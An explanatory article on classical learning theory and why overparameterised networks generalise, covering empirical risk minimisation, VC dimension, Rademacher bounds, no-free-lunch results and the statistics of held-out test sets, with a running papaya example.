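# Classical learning theory and overparameterised models: fixed distributions, empirical risk minimisation and generalisation

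## What does classical learning theory assume?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical theory of prediction from examples. Its central question is when a rule that does well on a finite set of examples will also do well on new ones. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) traces the subject to Russia in the 1960s. The theory became widely popular in the 1990s together with the support vector machine, a classification method built on it. Interest has since shifted to why large neural networks often fit their training examples without error and still predict well. The standard theorems do not account for this, as *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains.

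Much of the framework goes back to two papers. Bernoulli's theorem says that the frequency of a single event in repeated independent trials approaches the event's probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once, using the same sample for all of them. If each event is the set of cases on which a candidate rule errs, their theorem applies to error rates. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, added a computational requirement. A class of concepts counts as learnable only if an algorithm can find a good approximation to any of them in a feasible (polynomial) number of steps.

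### The set-up

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the framework with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to work out which papayas in the market are tasty. The newcomer judges each papaya by its colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy).

An *instance* x is the description of one case, here a pair of numbers such as (0.6, 0.7). The *label* y is the value to predict, 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. A *model* h, also called a hypothesis, predictor or classifier, is a function that assigns a label to every possible instance. The *data distribution* D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). It determines how often papayas of each colour and softness occur, and how likely a papaya with given features is to taste good. That likelihood need not be 0 or 1, since two papayas that look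 and feel the same may taste different, and tasters make mistakes.

The newcomer buys and tastes n papayas. The resulting *training sample* S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)) is *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed: each pair is a separate draw from D. A *loss* ℓ(h(x), y) puts a price on each prediction. The usual choice in classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for numerical labels a common choice is the squared difference (y − h(x))². Two averages of the loss then matter. The *true risk* is the expected loss on a new draw from D:

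R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], which under the 0-1 loss is the probability that h(x) ≠ y.

The *empirical risk*, or training error, is the average loss on the sample:

Rₙ(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)].

The newcomer can calculate the empirical risk. The true risk is what matters for future shopping, and nobody can calculate it without knowing D.

Someone who did know D could write down the best possible model at once. This is the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, which picks the likelier label at every point:

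b(x) = 1 if P(y = 1 | x) ≥ 1/2, and b(x) = 0 otherwise.

No model has a lower true risk than the Bayes-optimal predictor, but even it errs where the features leave the taste uncertain. For example, suppose colour and softness are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a papaya is tasty with probability 0.9 if its colour is above 0.25 and its softness is above 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The Bayes-optimal predictor predicts "tasty" only inside that region, and its true risk is 0.10.

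### Empirical risk minimisation

The true risk cannot be computed, so a learner looks for a model with low empirical risk instead. Without some restriction on the models considered, this can select one that has only memorised the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a model that returns the recorded taste of any papaya in the sample and predicts "not tasty" for every other papaya. It makes no mistakes on the sample but is useless for choosing new papayas.

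So the newcomer commits in advance to a *model class* H, a set of functions from which the answer must come. A very simple class contains the rules "tasty if softness exceeds t", one for each threshold t. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the instruction to choose from the class a model with the lowest empirical risk:

ĥ ∈ argmin Rₙ(h), taken over all h in H.

The symbol ∈ appears because several models may tie. If the sample contains papayas of softness 0.58 and 0.63 and none in between, every threshold between those values produces the same mistakes. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that ERM is therefore a rule and not quite an algorithm, since it doesn't specify how to break ties or how to carry out the search. The classical theorems hold for any way of breaking ties. Whether low training error is good evidence of low true risk depends on the model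 class and needs a separate argument.

### Three sources of excess error

Suppose the newcomer tastes 20 papayas, and suppose the search for the best threshold stops a little early. Four models are then in play.

| Model | Answers "tasty" when | Mistakes on the 20 papayas | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, Bayes-optimal | colour > 0.25 and softness > 0.50 | 2 | 0.10 |
| g, best in the class | softness > 0.50 | 4 | 0.20 |
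| ĥ, chosen by ERM | softness > 0.60 | 3 | 0.24 |
| a, actually returned | softness > 0.65 | 4 | 0.26 |

The returned model's *excess error* is the amount by which its true risk exceeds the Bayes-optimal predictor's, here 0.16. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three parts:

R(a) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(ĥ) − R(g)] + [R(a) − R(ĥ)].

The *approximation error*, R(g) − R(b), comes from restricting the choice of rules to the model class. It is 0.10 here because no rule about softness alone can exclude the soft green papayas. The *estimation error*, R(ĥ) − R(g), comes from judging rules by a finite sample. It is 0.04 because a threshold of 0.60 happened to look better than 0.50 on these 20 papayas. The *optimisation error*, R(a) − R(ĥ), comes from an imperfect search and accounts for the remaining 0.02. The figures in the table are for one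 training sample, whereas Bottou and Bousquet average each term over the random choice of sample.

Tasting more papayas typically reduces the estimation error but doesn't change the approximation error. A richer class can reduce the approximation error but tends to increase the estimation error. If the newcomer also allows a threshold on colour, the class contains the Bayes-optimal predictor and the approximation error is zero, but the newcomer now has to choose two numbers from only 20 papayas. Textbooks present this trade-off as the main decision in choosing a model class. Bottou and Bousquet added that computing time changes the decision. When time is scarce and data are plentiful, a rough search over many examples can beat a careful search over few.

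*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the optimisation error differently, measuring it on the training sample as Rₙ(a) minus the lowest empirical risk in the class. In the example, that gives 4/20 − 3/20 = 0.05 instead of 0.02. Unlike this version, Bottou and Bousquet's can be negative. If the search had stopped at a threshold of 0.55, the true risk would have been 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the empirical risk minimiser, giving an optimisation error of −0.02 by their definition.

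### The generalisation gap and the test error

The *generalisation gap* of a model is its true risk minus its empirical risk, R(h) − Rₙ(h). A model with a smaller gap can still predict worse, though people often confuse the two measures. In the table, the returned model has a higher true risk than ERM's choice (0.26 compared with 0.24) but a smaller gap (0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 compared with 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09).

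A more extreme case is a model that always answers "not tasty". On this island 40 per cent of papayas are tasty, so its true risk is 0.40. If 8 of the 20 sampled papayas are tasty, its empirical risk is also 0.40 and its gap is zero. The memorising model also answers "not tasty" for practically every new papaya, so its true risk is 0.40 too, but its empirical risk is 0 and its gap is 0.40. The two models do equally badly on new papayas, but only the memorising model's training error is misleading.

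The *test error* is a model's average loss on a held-out set of examples not used in training. It estimates the true risk, and subtracting the training error from it gives an estimate of the gap. The literature uses the term "generalization error" inconsistently. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, found it used both for the test error and for the test error minus the training error, and remarked that we care about the test error while the classical mathematics is good at bounding the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term for the true risk itself, and *Generalization Error Bounds for Optimization Algorithms via Stability* (2016) uses it for the excess over the lowest achievable risk. The gap and the true risk are equal for a model that fits its training data perfectly, which is one reason the confusion persists.

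### What "fixed distribution" means

The assumption that all data come from one fixed, unknown distribution has several parts, and they can fail separately.

Classical learning theory assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution, D. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf note, the set-up does not include time, so the order of the examples carries no information, and papayas from March follow the same D as papayas from October. Time series generally violate this assumption.

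Classical learning theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this assumption safe for a large collection of handwritten digits from many different writers. Their example of a bad violation is drug discovery, where testing a compound is expensive and chemists carefully choose the few they test, so the tested compounds are not a random sample.

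Classical learning theory assumes that new cases follow the same distribution as the training sample. This assumption is part of the definition of true risk, R(h), which averages the loss over D, the distribution that produced the sample. If a newcomer moves to another island and keeps using the model, R(h) still measures its average loss on papayas from the old island.

Finally, the theory assumes that the model has no effect on the data. Authors seldom state this, but it follows from the formula for R(h), where D is the same for every h. If growers notice which papayas the newcomer buys and start picking their fruit to match, each model produces its own distribution, and the newcomer can no longer choose between two models by comparing their R(h) under a single D.

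Under this assumption, D can be any distribution, and the labels can be arbitrarily noisy. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast this with standard statistics, where one usually assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family and estimates its parameters.

Few authors defend the assumption as a description of the world. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the common distribution a mathematical idealisation that separates the observed sample from the population of interest. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) lists independence and stationarity (a law that does not change over time) among the field's "assumptions of convenience". Sterkenburg and colleagues grant that the assumption is a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, but add that it is not in question in the puzzle about neural networks. This seems right, because the puzzle arises even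 when training and test images come from the same source. Changes in the distribution raise a further problem.

### Why the guarantees cover every distribution

A typical theorem in this framework has the following form, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call agnostic PAC learnability ("PAC" for *probably approximately correct*). For every accuracy ε and every failure probability δ there is a sample size n(ε, δ) such that, *for every distribution D*, an algorithm given at least that many i.i.d. examples returns a model h with

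R(h) ≤ R(g) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where g is again the best model in the class. The δ allows for bad luck. Even if 70 per cent of the island's papayas are tasty, there is some chance that every papaya in the sample was not. The ε allows for details of D that a finite sample misses.

The order of the quantifiers matters most here, because the sample size is fixed before the distribution and the guarantee therefore holds without any knowledge of D. This is useful in practice because someone who does not know D cannot check whether a narrower theorem covers it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf make the same point about algorithms, since an algorithm that succeeds under one distribution but fails under another is of little use when nobody knows which is the true one. The founding papers already had this feature. Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave sufficient conditions for uniform convergence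 that do not depend on the distribution, and Valiant let nature determine the distribution of examples "arbitrarily" and required success for every such distribution.

No algorithm can be guaranteed to come close to the Bayes-optimal predictor under every distribution, so the theorem guarantees only a result close to g. If every model in the class is poor, the result will be poor even though the guarantee holds. Analysts therefore have to use their knowledge of the problem when they choose the class, and *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) explicitly treats the class as the analyst's means of stating assumptions about the distribution. Because the guarantee covers every D, including the hardest, it may be far too pessimistic for the one at hand.

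### Networks, training and the standard datasets

A *neural network* is a model built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a nonlinear function such as max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with the output. Without the nonlinear function, each output of the network would just be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The multipliers in the sums and the added constants are the network's adjustable *parameters*, which most authors call its *weights*. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and the model class is the set of all such functions. A layer with p inputs and q outputs has (p + 1) · q parameters, so a papaya network with two inputs, 100 units in the middle and one output has 300 + 101 = 401.

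Training means adjusting the weights w to reduce the loss. *Gradient descent* computes the direction in which the average training loss rises fastest and takes a small step the other way. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) does this with one randomly chosen example at a time, or in practice a small batch:

w ← w − η · (gradient of ℓ at the chosen example),

where η is the step size. The 0-1 loss is useless for this purpose, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged and the gradient is zero. Practitioners therefore train on a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, and count mistakes afterwards.

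A network is *overparameterised* if it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, as the papaya network does with 401 parameters and 20 papayas. *Interpolation* means fitting the training data perfectly, including its noise. On the invented island, about one label in ten disagrees with the Bayes-optimal predictor, and an interpolating model reproduces those labels too. Many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, and ERM does not specify which to use.

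Most of the experiments in this field use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, usually split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs, but papers on generalisation usually use "ImageNet" to mean the subset from a 2012 competition, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Overparameterisation is easy to reach at these sizes. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, so a network with a single middle layer of 512 units has nearly 1.6 million parameters, more than thirty for every training image.

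## Why should low training error mean low error on new data?

ERM picks the model with the lowest training error, which only makes sense if training error is a good guide to true risk. For a single model, chosen before anyone has seen the data, it is. Suppose the newcomer settles on "tasty if softness exceeds 0.50" and then tastes n papayas. Each papaya is an independent draw from D, so the rule's training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and by the law of large numbers it approaches the true risk as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, adds a rate. For any ε > 0,

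P(|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)]. At δ = 0.05, ε is 0.30 for 20 papayas and 0.014 for 10,000.

Under ERM, however, the model depends on the sample, so the inequality no longer applies. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the formula is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used both to fit and to evaluate a classifier. The memorising model is the extreme case, since its training error is zero however badly it predicts on new data.

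### From one model to a finite class

Choosing the model with the lowest training error favours models that did well by luck. Suppose 100 models make predictions unrelated to taste, so that each is wrong half the time, and the models' mistakes are independent of one another. Each model has about a 0.13 per cent chance of making three or fewer mistakes on 20 papayas. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 12 per cent, and with 1,000 models it is 72 per cent. When this happens, ERM chooses one of these lucky models, although its true risk is 0.50.

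The *union bound* limits the damage. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the 100 models the sum is 0.129, close to the exact value of 0.121. Now let the events be "the training error of h is off by ε or more", one for each h in a class of |H| models. Hoeffding's inequality covers each event separately, so

P(|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε for some h in H) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nε²).

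Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every model in the class satisfies

|R(h) − Rₙ(h)| ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)].

The inequality holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one ERM picks after seeing the data. A class has this property, called *uniform convergence*, if for every ε and δ there is a sample size beyond which all the gaps in the class are at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the data distribution.

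Uniform convergence also justifies ERM as a way of finding a good model. If every gap is at most ε, then

R(ĥ) ≤ Rₙ(ĥ) + ε ≤ Rₙ(g) + ε ≤ R(g) + 2ε,

where ĥ is ERM's choice and g is the best model in the class. The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because no model has a lower training error than ĥ. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* treats these as separate benefits. ERM probably finds a model close to the best in the class, and its training error probably reveals whether that model is any good. Both probabilities describe the procedure before the sample arrives. They are not the probability that one particular model, already chosen, has a small gap.

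### A million models and a million weights

Take a class of a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Then ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so the bound is √(17.5/20,000), or about 0.03. The true risk of every model in the class is therefore within 3 percentage points of its training error, compared with 1.4 points for a single model chosen in advance. The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so a trillion models would raise it only to 4 points. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that someone who only needs an upper limit on the true risk can drop the 2 in ln(2/δ). Here that lowers the bound from 2.96 points to 2.90.

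The same formula covers neural networks, since a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 32,000,000 different settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, the bound is

√(22,200,000 / 100,000) ≈ 15.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that the true risk is at most the training error plus 15 is vacuous. Reducing the 15 to 1 would take 11 million images, and reducing it to 0.10 would take 1.1 billion.

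The calculation uses no information about the images or the training procedure. It also treats all settings of the weights alike, whereas a bound weighted by a prior, such as the one in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), is tighter for models to which the analyst gave more weight before seeing the data.

### Counting labellings instead of models

The finite-class bound doesn't help with an infinite class, such as all softness thresholds between 0 and 1. But most of these thresholds give the sample the same labels as nearby thresholds do. Thresholds of 0.600 and 0.601 disagree only about papayas with a softness between the two. On 20 papayas of differing softness, the whole class produces only 21 different labellings, because the labelling depends only on how many papayas lie below the threshold.

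This suggests counting labellings instead of models, but there is an obstacle. Two models that agree on the sample can still have different true risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this with a *ghost sample*, a second set of n draws from D that exists only in the proof. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the key step, which holds when nε² ≥ 2:

P(|R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε for some h) ≤ 2·P(|Rₙ(h) − R′ₙ(h)| > ε/2 for some h),

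where R′ₙ(h) is the error on the ghost sample. The right-hand side involves only 2n points, so models that agree on those points count as one. Zhao sketches the rest of the argument. Hold the 2n examples fixed, pair them up, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the real sample. For any one labelling, the two halves will rarely have very different error rates. A union bound over the labellings then completes the proof.

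A class *shatters* a set of m points if its models can produce all 2ᵐ possible labellings of them. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

The softness thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single papaya either way, but no threshold labels the harder of two papayas "tasty" and the softer one "not tasty". Adding a threshold on colour, so that the rules become "tasty if colour exceeds s and softness exceeds t", raises the VC dimension to 2. These rules shatter a pair of papayas if one is soft and green and the other hard and brown, but they cannot shatter any three, because a rule that labels both the greenest and the hardest "tasty" must label the remaining one "tasty" as well. Linear classifiers with p features have VC dimension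 p + 1. With two features, they are straight lines across the colour-softness square.

Around 1971, several mathematicians independently proved that a class with finite VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)ᵈ labellings of m points when m ≥ d, where e ≈ 2.718. This bound grows polynomially in m, while the chance of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially, so the decrease outweighs the growth when n is large.

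The resulting bounds have the same form as before, with d in place of ln|H|. In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* the version with explicit constants is

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √{(8/n)·[d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)]}.

For straight lines across the papaya square (d = 3), with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term in the VC bound is 0.16. The cruder finite-class bound gives 0.06, because a line stored as three 32-bit numbers belongs to a class of at most 2⁹⁶ models. So the constants in VC bounds can be very loose, but VC bounds have the advantage of not depending on how precisely the computer stores the numbers.

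### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension depends only on the class. *Rademacher complexity* also takes the data distribution into account, by measuring how well the class can fit random labels on typical inputs. Write each prediction as +1 or −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be fair coin flips with the same two values. Then

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n)·(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ],

where the average is over both the inputs and the coin flips. A value of c means that the best-fitting model agrees with a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the coin flips on average. A single fixed model has complexity 0, since it can only agree with half of them. A class that fits every labelling of the sample has complexity 1.

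For the softness thresholds, the Rademacher complexity works out at 0.31 with 20 papayas. In other words, the newcomer could typically find a threshold that "explains" 66 per cent of completely random tastes. With 10,000 papayas the complexity falls to 0.016. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the corresponding bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + 2·Rad(H) + √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)].

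With 10,000 papayas and δ = 0.05, the added terms come to 0.044. The VC bound above, with d = 1, gives 0.11 for the same class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that Rademacher bounds tend to be much sharper. These bounds are still vacuous for a class that can fit random labels perfectly, because Rad(H) is then 1.

### The fundamental theorem

For binary classification, these ideas come together in what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The following statements about a model class H are equivalent:

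- H has the uniform convergence property.
- ERM learns H, in the agnostic PAC sense.
- Some algorithm learns H in that sense.
- H has finite VC dimension.

According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis established the link between uniform convergence, ERM and VC dimension, and Blumer and colleagues connected it to Valiant's notion of learnability in the 1980s.

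Most of the proof is already done. Finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence through the ghost-sample argument, and uniform convergence gives learnability by ERM through the chain of inequalities ending in R(g) + 2ε. If ERM learns the class, then some algorithm does. The remaining step is to show that no algorithm can learn a class with infinite VC dimension.

If a class H has infinite VC dimension, then for every sample size n it shatters some set of 2n points. Let D be uniform over this set, with each point's label fixed in advance by a coin toss. A sample of n examples covers at most half of the points and gives no information about the labels of the rest. Any algorithm therefore gets half of the rest wrong on average, so its true risk averages at least 1/4. For any given algorithm, at least one labelling must be this bad, yet H contains a model with no errors under that labelling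 because it shatters the set. So for every n, there is a distribution on which the algorithm falls well short of the best model in H. With a shattered set of 100n points, the average risk is at least 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A quantitative version of the theorem says how much data a learnable class needs. Up to constant factors, the sample size is

n(ε, δ) ≈ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

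Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of examples needed, and doubling the VC dimension roughly doubles it. If the class contains a model with zero true risk, Zhao gives a better rate, with the number of examples growing roughly as 1/ε.

*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class with VC dimension 1 and a learning rule that always fits the sample but fails to learn, so the theorem also needs a technical condition to rule out such pathological sets. Models with numerical outputs need a different measure, the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only labellings that the models can produce by some margin. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) settled how large a margin uniform convergence requires in that setting. In more general learning problems, the equivalence can fail. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021)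 notes that some problems are learnable without uniform convergence. There are also convex problems on which ERM fails but another algorithm succeeds.

### Parameters are not capacity

A family of classifiers can have a VC dimension different from its number of parameters, although the two are equal for linear classifiers. The standard example is the family that labels a number x positive if sin(αx) > 0 and negative otherwise, which has a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

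To see why, suppose the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 should be labelled positive, negative and positive. Setting α = 101π works, because the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π have those signs. For the opposite labels, α = 1011π works. The general recipe is to start with 1, add 10 if the first point should be negative, 100 if the second should be, and 1,000 if the third should be, then multiply the total by π. The recipe extends to any number of points in this sequence, so the family can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points.

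All of this capacity comes from the unlimited precision of α, whose digits record the labels. If α were a 32-bit number, the class would have at most 2³² models, so its VC dimension could not exceed 32.

The VC dimension can also be much smaller than the number of parameters. Suppose all the data lie within a ball of radius 1, and consider only linear classifiers that keep every point at least 0.2 away from the dividing surface. According to a result that von Luxburg and Schölkopf cite, the VC dimension of this class is at most 101, even if the data have a million features. The result is awkward to apply because this minimum distance, called the margin, must be part of the class's definition before the data arrive, and nobody knows in advance what margin a trained classifier will achieve.

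For ordinary neural networks, capacity does grow with the number of weights. Zhao shows that networks whose units output only signs have VC dimension at most of order p·ln p, where p is the number of parameters, because such a network can produce at most (en)ᵖ labellings of n points. Shattering the points requires all 2ⁿ labellings, and for a million parameters 2ⁿ exceeds (en)ᵖ once n passes about 26 million. Van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, gives a VC dimension of roughly the number of parameters for networks whose units compute max(t, 0), and of the order of its square for networks with smooth S-shaped units. Van Erven notes that networks in practice have many more parameters than examples, although the theory requires the reverse.

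### Trading fit for simplicity

What should someone do who doesn't know how rich a class to use? Vapnik's answer was *structural risk minimisation* (SRM). Arrange the candidate classes in a nested sequence H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Hₖ, from the least to the most flexible, and let εᵢ(n, δ) be the uniform convergence bound for class i. Giving each class a share δ/k of the failure probability makes all k bounds hold together, by another union bound. SRM then chooses the model that minimises

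Rₙ(h) + εᵢ(n, δ/k),

where Hᵢ is the smallest class containing h. The added term is a penalty for capacity, so a model from a richer class has to earn its place with a better fit.

The table shows an invented example with three classes, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. The penalties come from the finite-class bound.

| Class | Number of models | Lowest training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
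| H₁ | 100 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| H₂ | 10⁶ | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| H₃ | 10³⁰ | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

ERM over all three classes would choose the model with a training error of 0.05. SRM chooses the one with 0.12 because it has the better guarantee. With 100,000 examples and the same training errors, the penalties would shrink to a tenth of their size, and SRM would choose from H₃ instead.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that SRM justifies a preference for simplicity without requiring the truth to be simple. Someone who wants a guarantee that connects training error to true risk has to limit capacity or penalise it. Few people minimise these bounds directly. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that the bounds are too loose for that and serve more as an intellectual justification for standard methods. The usual method is regularisation, which minimises Rₙ(h) + λΩ(h).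 Here Ω measures the complexity of an individual function, which can be how much it fluctuates, and λ sets how heavily that complexity is penalised. SRM's penalty instead depends on the capacity of a whole class, which is low if the class has only a few models, even if each of them is an intricate function.

The same reasoning produces the U-shaped curve of test error against capacity found in most textbooks. Training error keeps falling as the class grows, because a larger class always fits the training data at least as well as a smaller one inside it. Test error falls at first, then rises once the estimation error grows faster than the approximation error shrinks. Models to the left of the minimum *underfit*, because they are too simple to capture the pattern, and models to the right *overfit*, because they adapt to the noise in their sample. On this view, the aim is to choose a model class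 near the bottom of the U.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that uniform convergence theorems bound the estimation error, which accounts for one arm of the curve, but no comparable theorem covers the approximation error, which accounts for the other. The approximation error depends on how well the class suits the problem, and therefore on what the analyst knows.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that even a very clever algorithm cannot do without such knowledge. Suppose three papayas remain untasted and all eight ways of labelling them are equally likely. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it makes no mistakes under one of the eight labellings, one mistake under three of them, two mistakes under another three, and three mistakes under the last. The average is 1.5 mistakes out of 3, the same as guessing, even for an algorithm that predicts the opposite of what the sample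 suggests.

A version of the no-free-lunch theorem without averaging uses the same construction as the fundamental theorem. For every algorithm and every sample size, there is a distribution on which the Bayes-optimal predictor makes no mistakes but the algorithm does barely better than guessing. Some methods, such as suitable nearest-neighbour rules, still approach the Bayes-optimal predictor under every distribution as the sample grows. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that this is consistent with the theorem because it concerns the limit of infinite data. For any fixed amount of data, there is still a distribution on which the method does badly.

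*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) disputes some authors' conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified, because that conclusion treats an algorithm as something that takes in only data. Many standard algorithms, including ERM, also need a model class, which the analyst can choose using prior knowledge. It is then reasonable to require the algorithm to do as well as possible relative to that class, and ERM does so for classes of finite VC dimension. Averaging over all labellings also gives equal weight to worlds in which a papaya's softness has nothing to do with its taste, which few people would consider plausible.

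### Rich classes on particular distributions

The fundamental theorem determines when a guarantee is available for *every* distribution. If a class has infinite VC dimension, or a VC dimension far larger than the sample, then any given algorithm will fail on some distribution, but not necessarily on the one at hand. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about neural networks, arguing that low capacity is necessary for the guarantee but that a model can generalise well without that guarantee. The theorem does not imply the rising arm of the U-curve either, because although the upper bound on the estimation error grows with capacity, the error itself may stay well below the bound.

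The newcomer could change the memorising model to use the best softness threshold for new papayas, while still returning the recorded taste for any papaya in the sample. This modified rule has zero training error, so it minimises empirical risk over the class of all possible functions, which has infinite VC dimension. Since softness and colour vary continuously, a new papaya almost never matches an old one exactly, so the rule's true risk is that of the threshold alone, which was 0.24 in the earlier example with 20 papayas. The original memorising model also has zero training error, but its true risk was 0.40. If taste depended only on whether softness exceeded some fixed value, the modified rule would approach the Bayes-optimal predictor as the sample grew, although nobody could have predicted this from a theorem about the capacity of its class.

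## What does a held-out test set establish?

The newcomer could show that the modified memorising rule works by testing it on new papayas, though no theorem about capacity could have shown this. Suppose the newcomer fixes the rule, buys 10,000 more papayas and counts the rule's mistakes on them. The rule depends on the first 20 papayas but not on the new ones, so Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it does to a rule chosen before any tasting. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, attributes the difference between training and test error to whether the model is fixed before or after the examples are seen. Once a model is fixed, its losses on fresh examples are independent draws from one distribution, but its losses on the training examples are not, because replacing one of those examples can change the model and therefore its loss on all the others.

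With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin on a single model's true risk is √(3.69/20,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. This margin doesn't depend on the class the model came from, so it applies even to the network with a million 32-bit weights, for which the finite-class bound was vacuous.

Testing several models widens the margin only slightly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) notes that the finite-class bound covers any list of models chosen before anyone sees the test data. The bound then depends on the number of models tested, not the number that training could have returned. For 1,000 models, the margin is √(10.6/20,000) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

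### Training, validation and test sets

Examples that have helped to train a model cannot also serve as a held-out check on it, so practitioners usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on the *training set*. They use the *validation set* to choose *hyperparameters*, the settings that training does not fit, such as the step size, the strength of regularisation and the width of the network. Many also stop training when the validation error starts to rise. They then measure the finished model's error on the *test set*.

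Choosing the model with the lowest validation error favours models that did well by chance, as ERM does. If 1,000 candidates all have a true risk of 10 per cent and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will typically have an error of about 9 per cent on 10,000 validation examples. Measuring the chosen model's error on a fresh test set removes this bias. Schmidt argues that there is little statistical difference between tuning hyperparameters on validation data and training on them, because in both cases the model depends on the data used to evaluate it.

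If the newcomer has only 20 papayas, he can't set many aside for testing. *Cross-validation* lets him use every papaya for both training and testing. He divides the papayas into five groups of four, trains on four of the groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. The average of the five errors estimates how well the training procedure does with 16 papayas, not how well the final model does after training on all 20. Any two of the five training sets share 12 papayas, so the errors are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't directly apply. Training a large network five times often takes too much compute, so researchers use a single split instead.

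### Choosing models by their test scores

The 2.3-point guarantee requires the list of models to be fixed before any of them is tested. But researchers usually test a model, look at the score, change something and test again, which is called *adaptive reuse* of the test set. The second model then depends on the test set through the first model's score, so the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires no longer holds.

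Blum and Hardt describe an attack that lowers the reported error on a held-out test set without any learning. Suppose a competition publishes its test inputs, keeps the labels secret, and reports the error of any list of labels a participant submits. The participant submits k lists of coin flips, keeps those with a reported error of at most one half, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. The kept lists agree with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these advantages. With 4,000 secret labels and 1,000 random lists, by a normal approximation, the final submission would have a reported error of about 39 per cent but an error of 50 per cent on new data. The gap between reported and true error grows as √(k/n) under this attack, where n is now the number of held-out examples, but only as √((ln k)/n) for submissions fixed in advance.

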